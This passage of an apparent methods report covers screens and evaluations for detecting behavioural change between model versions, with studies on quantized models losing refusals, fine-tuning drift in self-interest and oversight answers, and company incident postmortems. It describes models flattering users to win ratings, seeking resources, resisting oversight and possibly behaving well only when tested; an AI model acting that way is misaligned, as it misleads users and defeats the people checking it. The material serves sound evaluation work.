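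A rate of 0.5% among the 94,575 unflagged pairs would mean about 470 missed changes. Since reviewers found 450 changes among the flagged pairs, recall could be as low as 450 / 920, or 49%. The clean audit therefore cannot rule out that the screen misses half of all changes.

To show that the screen missed no more than 50 pairs, the company would have to read about 5,700 unflagged pairs and find no misses among them. At a minute per pair, this would take 95 hours, longer than reading the flagged pairs. The audit would probably find some misses, because a screen with exactly 50 misses would have about three in a sample of this size. After finding three, the company could claim only that there are no more than about 130 misses in total and that recall is at least 78%.

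The company can find more misses in the same hours by sampling more heavily just below the cutoff. Under the bell-curve assumption, 35 of the 50 misses would be among the 10,000 unflagged pairs with the highest scores. To estimate the total, it multiplies the misses found in each score range by the number of pairs that each sampled pair represents, then adds the results. It still has to sample the low scores, because a screen can give low scores to changes it should catch. For example, an embedding screen may give a reversed instruction one of the lowest distances in the set.

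Reviewers should not know which pairs the screen flagged. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the LLM judge's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it. A company can avoid this by mixing audit pairs with flagged ones. It should also have a second person check every apparent miss, since a reviewer who marks 2% of unchanged pairs as changed would report more than 100 false misses in a sample of 5,700.

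### Planting known changes

A company can also measure misses by creating changes deliberately and counting how many the screen flags. It might take 200 unchanged pairs, alter one answer in each, and mix them with the rest. If the screen flags 180 of these, its recall for this kind of change is 90%, with a 95% interval from 85% to 93%. This takes far less reading than an audit because the company knows where the changes are. The company can also vary the size of the changes, for example from a slightly different dose to a tenfold error, to find the smallest change that the screen reliably detects.

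The simulation in which Rath moved refusals to other questions was part of a larger experiment of this kind, which altered a model's recorded answers and tested whole sets of them. The model, SmolLM2-1.7B, had answered 12,148 questions about social groups that gave no basis for choosing a person, so "unknown" was always correct. It had also answered 12,148 questions that did give enough information. Rath damaged the records in three ways, at several strengths:

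- turning some "unknown" answers into stereotyped ones;
- moving "unknown" answers to other questions, so that the totals stayed the same;
- replacing some answers on the informative questions with "unknown".

For each strength of damage, Rath resampled the questions 100 times and counted how often each measure moved outside the model's ordinary variation, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the detection rates for the first two kinds of damage at 5% strength.

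| Measure | "Unknown" became a stereotype | "Unknown" moved to other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Total share of stereotyped answers | 44% | 13% |
| Total share of "unknown" answers | 87% | 10% |
| Refusals turned into stereotypes, counted question by question | 98% | 95% |
| Correlation of refusal rates across questions | 8% | 99% |

The minimum detectable change, taken here as the smallest change detected 80% of the time, is below 5% for the third measure on both kinds of damage. For the correlation, it depends entirely on the kind of damage, because losing a few refusals at random hardly affects which questions the model refuses most often. The question-by-question count worked because Rath subtracted the number of changes that occur when the same model is rerun.

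The third kind of damage made the model less useful, but a common bias score showed an improvement in 99% of repetitions. That score counts how often the model chooses a stereotype that the information contradicts, so answering "unknown" unnecessarily lowers it. When Rath computed the score only on answers that named a person, it showed a false improvement in 12% of repetitions.

These detection rates apply to one small model and to simple edits made independently of one another. Real training may change answers in clusters or in several ways at once. Fine-tuning a model on increasing doses of altered data is more realistic, but it costs more and the exact size of the change is harder to know. With either method, the company measures recall only for changes that someone thought to plant, while a random audit can also find unexpected ones.

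### Estimating the true rate of change

Once a company knows a screen's error rates, it can estimate how many outputs changed without finding each one. If the screen catches a share s of changed items and wrongly flags a share f of unchanged ones, the flagged share is m = f + (s − f)r, as in the earlier example of a judge that counts refusals. Solving for the true rate r gives

$$\hat r=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

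This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge with s = 90% and f = 10% labels 26% of answers as refusals, the corrected rate is (26 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 20%.

In the running example, the screen flags 5.425% of pairs, so the estimate is 0.425 / 85, or 0.5%, which is correct. But the estimate depends heavily on f. If the company believed f was 5.2% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 0.27%. With f = 5.5%, it would be slightly below zero, which is impossible.

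Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt the correction to LLM judges and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. The variance behind it is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\approx\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{N}+\frac{(1-r)^2f(1-f)}{n_0}+\frac{r^2s(1-s)}{n_1}\right]$$

where N is the number of screened items, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of known unchanged and changed items used to measure f and s. With 2,000 null pairs and 200 planted changes, the standard error in the running example is 0.58 percentage points, more than the 0.5% being estimated. Almost all of it comes from f. A null test on all 100,000 prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.12 points, at the cost of running the reference model again but without any extra human reading.

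The correction is also unstable when s and f are close together, because the standard error is divided by s − f. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an average s − f of 0.41 for judging which of two answers people preferred and 0.05 for judging whether code was correct. Dividing by these values multiplies the standard error by about 2.4 for the preference task and 20 for the code task.

Too few labels can make the correction useless even with a good judge. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated one error rate on a film dataset from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected values were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had more labels for estimating how often pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. Its classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others. The study resampled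 these error rates along with the papers, so its intervals reflect the uncertainty in both. Still, 3 of 94 is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from 1% to 9%, which would be far too wide a range for measuring a change in 0.5% of outputs.

No formula can correct the results from the coffee agent's gate. The gate flagged nothing and caught none of the known defects, so m, s and f are all zero and the correction becomes zero divided by zero.

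### When human labels are worth more

A company with a fixed number of human labels could skip the judge and estimate the rate directly from a random sample. Lee and colleagues show that if the true rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate on both classes, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the direct one. By the same formula, a true rate of 0.5% requires an accuracy of at least 99.5%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between anonymous models' answers, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. For a company looking for changes, null tests make the corrected judge more likely to beat human labels alone, because they measure f without using any of those labels.

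Prediction-powered inference is another way to improve an estimate with labels. It takes the flagged share and subtracts the screen's average error on a randomly chosen labelled sample. If a screen flags 26% of outputs, and on the sample it flags 6 percentage points more than human reviewers do, the estimate is 20%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

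However, the labelled sample has to resemble the outputs being measured. A company that deliberately collects many changed examples for calibration would get a biased result. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias as long as s and f stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* tested it on calibration sets with different shares of positive cases and found an average bias of less than 0.007, while the bias of the paper's own method reached 0.14.

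But s and f often differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38).

| Method | Estimated advantage for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
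|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the wrong conclusion more extreme. Correcting with separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only the last method favoured the right model, and it overstated that model's advantage.

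On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in the judge's s − f between the two models included zero. The models' true accuracies were almost identical, but the shared correction still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead. For a comparison before and after an update, Fiedler's results support labelling some outputs from both versions, reporting the judge's error rates for each version, and making a weaker claim if those rates differ.

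### Combining screens

Running two screens can reduce one kind of error, usually by increasing the other. If a company flags a pair when either screen does, it will miss fewer changes but raise more false alarms, and flagging it only when both do has the opposite effect. The table applies both rules to the running example, using two screens that each have 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

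| Rule | Changes found | Changes missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 450 | 50 | 4,975 | 8.3% |
| Either flags, independent errors | 495 | 5 | 9,701 | 4.9% |
| Either flags, errors correlated at 0.5 | 473 | 27 | 7,338 | 6.0% |
| Both flag, independent errors | 405 | 95 | 249 | 62% |
| Both flag, errors correlated at 0.5 | 428 | 72 | 2,612 | 14% |

Requiring both screens to agree cuts false flags by a factor of 20 if their errors are independent, but by less than half if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The either-flags rule also loses much of its benefit at that correlation, missing 27 changes instead of the 5 it misses when errors are independent. A second screen would add nothing if it always made the same mistakes as the first.

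Two embedding screens are likely to make the same errors, because many encoders place a reversed statement close to the original. Combining screens that measure different things works better. In Rath's experiment, the total share of "unknown" answers detected most losses of refusals but few relocations, while the correlation across questions did the opposite. Flagging a version when either measure moved would have detected at least 87% of the losses and 99% of the relocations. The false-alarm rate of this rule could be as high as 10%, so a company that tolerates only 5% would have to make both cutoffs stricter.

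Two very different screens can raise the same false alarm if they compare the same pair of answers. When an unchanged model happens to recommend surgery in one answer and physiotherapy in the other, an embedding screen and an LLM judge may both correctly report a difference. Requiring the screens to agree does not remove this sampling noise, but running the second screen on freshly sampled answers can. The company should set the cutoffs for the pair by running a null test on the whole procedure, including any resampling, because how often the screens' errors coincide cannot be calculated from their separate false-positive rates.

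## What flags can and cannot say compared with full behavioural evaluation

A company can use a screen to choose which outputs people review first, or to decide which model versions get a full behavioural evaluation. It can also use the screen in place of the evaluation when the screen flags nothing.

Using flags to order a review queue requires the least accuracy, because the screen only has to do better than random selection. In the running example, reviewers find a real change in about one in 12 flagged pairs, compared with one in 200 random pairs. In Kadadekar's batching study, most flags were false, but screening still narrowed 31,410 outputs to 63 candidates. The main danger is that a screen ranks harmless changes above harmful ones, as Frias's drift guard did when "must" became "should". Planting a few changes of the kind that matters would show whether a screen has this problem.

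The other two uses need stronger evidence, because a version that passes the screen can reach users without further tests.

### When quality scores replace safety tests

A model's weights usually take 16 bits each. Quantization to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 possible values. This shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, but slightly changes nearly every weight. Developers often check first that the compressed model still writes good answers, and test its safety later or not at all.

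In June 2026, Kadadekar examined this shortcut in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, which covers 51 combinations of model and format built from six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. Most use GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers, at up to seven levels of precision. Another 11 were made with AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample text to decide how to round weights to 4 bits. Six of the 51 are reference versions, and the other 45 are compressed.

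Each version answered 735 prompts that measured quality and 468 that measured safety. One quality score was BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the tokens in an answer with those in a reference answer. The safety prompts tested refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

In ten compressed versions, BERTScore stayed near the reference version's level or rose, while refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points.

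| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore, in points | Change in refusals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
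| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

A team that tested safety only after a drop in quality would probably have approved all ten versions. The smallest falls in safety are close to the study's 10-point cutoff, so a few wrong labels could remove those versions from the list, but no plausible labelling error explains a fall of 55 points or more. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the original judge on 89.9% of them. None of the ten versions changed category, but both judges are language models and no person labelled the answers.

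The study also correlated quality with safety within each model. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. Unrelated measures would usually produce the same pattern, since their correlations would have the same sign in all six models only about 3% of the time. The result is therefore evidence that quality does not reliably track safety, but not that the two conflict.

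### A screen that decides which versions to test

Kadadekar also built a screen for the second use, choosing which compressed versions need direct safety tests. It relies on the stock phrases with which models refuse. In the versions that lost the most refusals, the remaining ones tended to open in more varied ways and run longer. The Refusal Template Stability Index measures this with four features of a version's refusals:

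- the share that begin with the most common opening;
- the number of different openings, relative to the number of refusals;
- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when they are spread more evenly;
- the average length in tokens.

For each feature, the program computes the change from the reference version, ignores its sign, and rescales it so that the smallest change in the study becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The index is a weighted sum of the four results,

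$$\mathrm{RTSI}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i\,\phi_i,\qquad w_i\propto|r_i|$$

where φ_i is the rescaled change and r_i is the correlation between that feature's change and the loss of refusals. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the most common opening's share of refusals fell by 33.5 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Its index was 0.43. Versions below 0.10 count as low risk, and the rest go to direct safety testing.

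| | Sent to safety testing | Low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality acceptable, refusals much lower | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Other compressed versions | 12 | 23 | 35 |
| Total | 22 | 23 | 45 |

The screen flagged all ten dangerous versions for testing, along with 12 of the other 35. Counting those 12 as false alarms gives a false-positive rate of 34% and a precision of 45%. But some of them deserved testing for other reasons. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for example, had lost both quality and safety. In this setting, a false alarm only leads to a test that a cautious company would have run anyway.

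The misses matter more. The 95% lower bound of 72% for the detection rate assumes that the ten dangerous versions are independent, but they come from only five models, so the real uncertainty is greater. A low score also gives only limited reassurance. None of the 23 versions scored as low-risk was dangerous, but even if the versions were independent, that result would be compatible with a danger rate of up to 12% among low-scoring versions, compared with the 22% observed across all 45.

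Kadadekar also fitted the screen on the same versions used to report its accuracy. To check the result, the study left out one version at a time, recomputed the weights and ranges from the other 44, and scored the missing version. The screen still sent all ten dangerous versions to testing. However, when one version of Llama 3.2 1B was left out, the others remained in the data, and the features and cutoff stayed the same throughout. Leaving out a whole model at a time would be a harder test. The study calls for recalibrating the index before using it with another judge family, models of 13 billion parameters or more, or prompts in other languages.

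A much simpler rule would have done equally well on these data. A company that tested every AWQ, GPTQ, 3-bit and 2-bit version would have tested 23 versions, one more than the index flagged, and caught all ten. This rule benefits from hindsight, but so do the index's weights and cutoff. The index is worth computing only if it can separate dangerous from safe versions in the same format. It did not do this for AWQ and GPTQ, because it flagged all 11 versions, including the four that were not among the ten.

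The index also fails when a model stops refusing completely. Kadadekar tried it on published answers to a role-play jailbreak. Llama 2 refused in 79 of 100 attempts, and another model, Vicuna, never refused. With no refusals from Vicuna to analyse, the program computed a score of zero, which would normally mean low risk, so Kadadekar reports the case as insufficient data. A company using such an index should send any version with missing features straight to testing.

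Signals from inside the models could not replace behavioural evaluation. On a subset of 17 versions, the shift in first-token entropy did not separate dangerous versions from the rest. The internal direction associated with refusal was nearly unchanged in every quantized version (cosine similarity above 0.97), even in those that had lost most of their refusals.

For models this small, screening saves a modest amount of compute. Generating the study's safety answers took about 35 GPU-hours and labelling them with the judge took another 15, or roughly one GPU-hour per version, so a company could test every version. Screening is more useful when a full evaluation needs human reviewers or long agent tasks.

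### What a fuller evaluation adds

Kaplan's drift study, published in October 2026, is an example of a fuller evaluation. Its self-interest questions test whether a model declines money, access or influence beyond what its task needs, its oversight questions test whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and a third set tests whether it refuses harmful requests.

Kaplan wrote 30 questions on self-interest and 30 on oversight, then had another model paraphrase each one six times, for 180 prompts per behaviour. Each question had to have an aligned answer that no reasonable reviewer would dispute, make clear who had authority, and avoid asking a chatbot for something it could not do in a chat, such as sending an email. The harmful-request test used 35 existing questions without paraphrases.

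An LLM classifier sorted the answers into fixed categories. On self-interest, for example, an answer could decline the extra resource, seek it or hedge, and only declining counted as aligned. In a sample of 60 answers, the classifier agreed with reviewers on 96% of those that took a clear position. An AI assistant did most of the reviews, and Kaplan labelled 20 answers.

Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan treats each question as the independent unit when computing confidence intervals. Counting all 180 prompts as independent would make the result look more precise than it is.

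The study also reports the minimum detectable change at 80% power and the 5% significance level, which is 2.8 times the standard error. This ranges from about 3 to 23 percentage points across all the comparisons the study lists, three of which are shown in the table.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful training against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
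| Qwen without reasoning, 25% against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, 0% against unmodified model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The test is most precise for self-interest with reasoning on because Qwen then gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time, which leaves little random variation. A company needs four times as many questions to halve the minimum detectable change. A better classifier would help much less, since the current one accounts for only 2% to 16% of the variability.

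If a behavioural evaluation with a minimum detectable change of 3 points finds no change, a 10-point change is very unlikely. We can't conclude the same when a screen flags nothing, unless the company has measured how often the screen misses items it should flag, for example by auditing unflagged items.

### Known doses and a hidden change

Kaplan tested the instrument on real changes by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 answers to medical questions. Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100%, kept the questions and the amount of training the same, and compared each model with one trained only on correct answers.

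Fine-tuning on correct advice also changed behaviour. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. A screen that compared the original model with one trained on harmful advice could have correctly flagged the drop in refusals, but a team might then have blamed the harmful advice for a drop that fine-tuning on correct advice can also cause. Finding the cause requires a second fine-tuning run without the suspect data.

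Qwen can reason in writing before it answers, and users can switch this off. The table gives the change in aligned answers on self-interest, in points, and the share of harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, on | Harmful medical answers, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
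| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice, but the same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers when reasoning was off. In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the difference from 21 points to 5.

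Kaplan found little sign that the model was deliberately hiding bad intentions. Fewer than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. Reasoning may restore the effects of the model's earlier safety training, or the fine-tuning may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning, since the training examples contained no reasoning.

Results from either a screen or a full evaluation may not hold when the reasoning setting changes. With reasoning on, the 75% result put any change in self-interest within about 3 points of zero, but that bound did not hold for the same weights with reasoning off. A screen comparing final answers with reasoning on would have had almost nothing to detect. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so they should test each setting they intend to use.

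Other signals showed that Qwen had changed, but not whether the change was harmful. The original model almost never used up its token limit before answering. After fine-tuning on correct advice, it did so at least once on 30% of the prompts, compared with 40% after fully harmful advice. Readings of the model's internal state closely tracked the share of harmful advice, but correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the harmful content then added to it. A screen based on either signal would have flagged the harmless fine-tune too.

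The instrument still covers only a small part of what a model might do. Kaplan tested two fairly small models in a chat format, on three behaviours. A model that had started inventing citations could have passed. A screen that looks for differences not specified in advance can help identify what to evaluate next, although such screens have also missed planted traits.

### Confirming a flag on new prompts

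Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run on seven dimensions of alignment. In that run, fully harmful training reduced aligned answers on self-interest by about 18 points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 30. On newly written questions, they fell by 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. Aligned answers on oversight fell by about 16 points in the preliminary run, but by less than 3 on the new questions with reasoning on.

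Some shrinkage is normal when a result is chosen because it is the largest of several, since random error tends to have exaggerated it. The interval for self-interest implies a standard error of about 6 points. If all seven dimensions had errors of that size and none had changed, the largest apparent fall would still average about 8 points.

Screens can make random variation look like a change in behaviour because they select the most extreme of thousands of items. Suppose both versions of a model refuse each of 1,000 prompts 20% of the time. Comparing one answer to each prompt from each version will find about 160 prompts that only the new version refused. A reviewer who reads those pairs will see a new refusal every time. If the reviewer gives both versions the same 160 prompts again, each will refuse about 32, and the apparent change will disappear.

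Collecting new answers to the same prompts removes this kind of error, but it doesn't show how widely the change applies. A company that retested only the exam questions on which Llama 3.1 did reliably worse than Llama 3 in Cacioli's study would find a decline each time, even though the newer version was slightly better overall. To make a claim about medical questions in general, the company has to write or sample medical questions that played no part in raising the flag.

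A confirmation test could follow these steps.

1. Turn the flag into a specific claim, such as "the new version refuses more questions about medication".
2. Collect new prompts that test the claim, and fix the scoring rules before seeing any answers.
3. Sample both versions on the same servers with the same settings, and sample the reference model a second time as a null test.
4. Report the size of the change with a confidence interval, along with the minimum detectable change.

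A modest number of prompts can be enough when the suspected change is large. Detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 20% takes about 200 independent answers per version. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 by Kaplan's calculation, and more if many answers are to the same questions.

If the new prompts show no change, the flag may have been noise, or the change may be limited to the original cases. For a serious failure, such as recommending a dangerous dose, the company should also resample the original prompt many times, because a fault that affects only one kind of question can still hurt someone.

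### What company tests missed

Published incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic describe problems that both quick checks and more formal evaluations missed. One is the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI launched despite its expert testers' unease. OpenAI says that some testers were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery, and that it decided to launch because the update did well in a test with a small number of users.

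That user test was poorly suited to detecting flattery. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the test's measures included the same ratings. A model that had learned to please users could therefore score well by flattering them. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect flattery either.

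The testers' unease was a vague flag. OpenAI weighed it against the favourable scores instead of testing what felt wrong. Its researchers were already studying related behaviours, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not part of the release process. Two days after the rollout finished, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural concerns even when user tests look good.

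Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a different problem, in which faults affected only some requests. On August 5, the service began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, then rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Two more faults began in late August. One could insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could drop the most probable token from consideration.

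Users reported a decline in Claude's responses in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the problematic conversations.

A benchmark can miss such a fault. Suppose engineers send 1,000 questions through the live service, and a misrouted request is 20 percentage points more likely to get a wrong answer. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the average score falls by 0.16 points, far less than the standard error of about 1.3 points for a score near 80%. If 16% are affected, it falls by 3.2 points, which is still easy to mistake for noise when comparing two single runs. A benchmark run on a separate test server would not be affected by the routing fault.

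A simple rule could have caught some of the corrupted answers more easily. Thai script rarely belongs in an answer to an English question unrelated to Thai, so even a few cases per million answers would justify an investigation. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

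In April 2026 Anthropic reported another decline in quality, this time in its programming tool Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three product changes made in March and April. The API was unaffected, so a monitor that sent test prompts there, such as one that tracks log-probabilities or border inputs, would not have detected the decline.

One of the changes lowered the default amount of reasoning. Performance had been only slightly worse on most tasks in internal tests, but users noticed, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month. Another change contained a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use did not reveal the bug. A test suite that never leaves a session idle for more than an hour cannot trigger this bug, however many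 questions it contains.

The third was an instruction to write shorter responses. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Because this was one result among several, it may overstate the effect. Anthropic still had good reason to remove the instruction at once, since removing it had little downside and users were already complaining. The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

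Some changes are too unusual for anyone to have written a test for them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in tone, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for the check to include them. Word counts showed that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%.

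The counts also helped OpenAI find the cause. Responses using the "Nerdy" personality setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of other responses. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage this personality usually gave higher scores to answers containing the creatures. The habit had also spread to answers without the personality setting. By the time the company found the cause, it had started training GPT-5.5, which showed the same habit.

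An automated comparison of word frequencies might have found the change without the researcher's suggestion, but it would have needed a lot of text. If one answer in 10,000 had originally mentioned a goblin, detecting a 175% rise would have taken about 96,000 answers per version. Searching 50,000 words, with a correction for multiple tests, would have taken about 400,000 answers per version. Someone would still have had to read examples, because most uses of "frog", another word the investigation found, were legitimate.

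In all four cases, users gave important early signals, and formal measurements later helped to identify or confirm the problem. These accounts show that a full evaluation can miss a change when it tests the wrong behaviour, uses the wrong setting or produces results that are too noisy. They cannot be used to estimate how often company tests fail, because companies rarely publish long explanations of faults they catch before release.

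### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has also tried deployment simulation, which combines a broad search for failures with an estimate of how often they will occur (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). The researchers take past conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last answer and have the new model write a replacement. OpenAI says it searches these replacements for new kinds of failure and uses their frequency to predict how often they will occur after release. It can then compare the predictions with real traffic.

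Ordinary tests often differ from real use, and models can often recognise them. Two LLM judges rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like tests, and the average was 6 on a 7-point scale. In that study, drift was no higher or lower on the questions that looked most like tests, but a model that deliberately behaves well when tested could still pass. Tests built from real conversations are harder to recognise.

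According to The Decoder, the method correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. Predicting whether a failure will become more or less common is easier than predicting its exact rate, so this figure alone does not show how accurate the estimated rates are.

Replaying conversations also leaves some changes untested. The new model writes only the next answer, so the replay cannot show how the conversation would have continued. Past conversations may contain few examples of uses that become common only after release. Like any random sample of prompts, a replay can miss rare failures, so finding them still requires prompts designed to provoke them.
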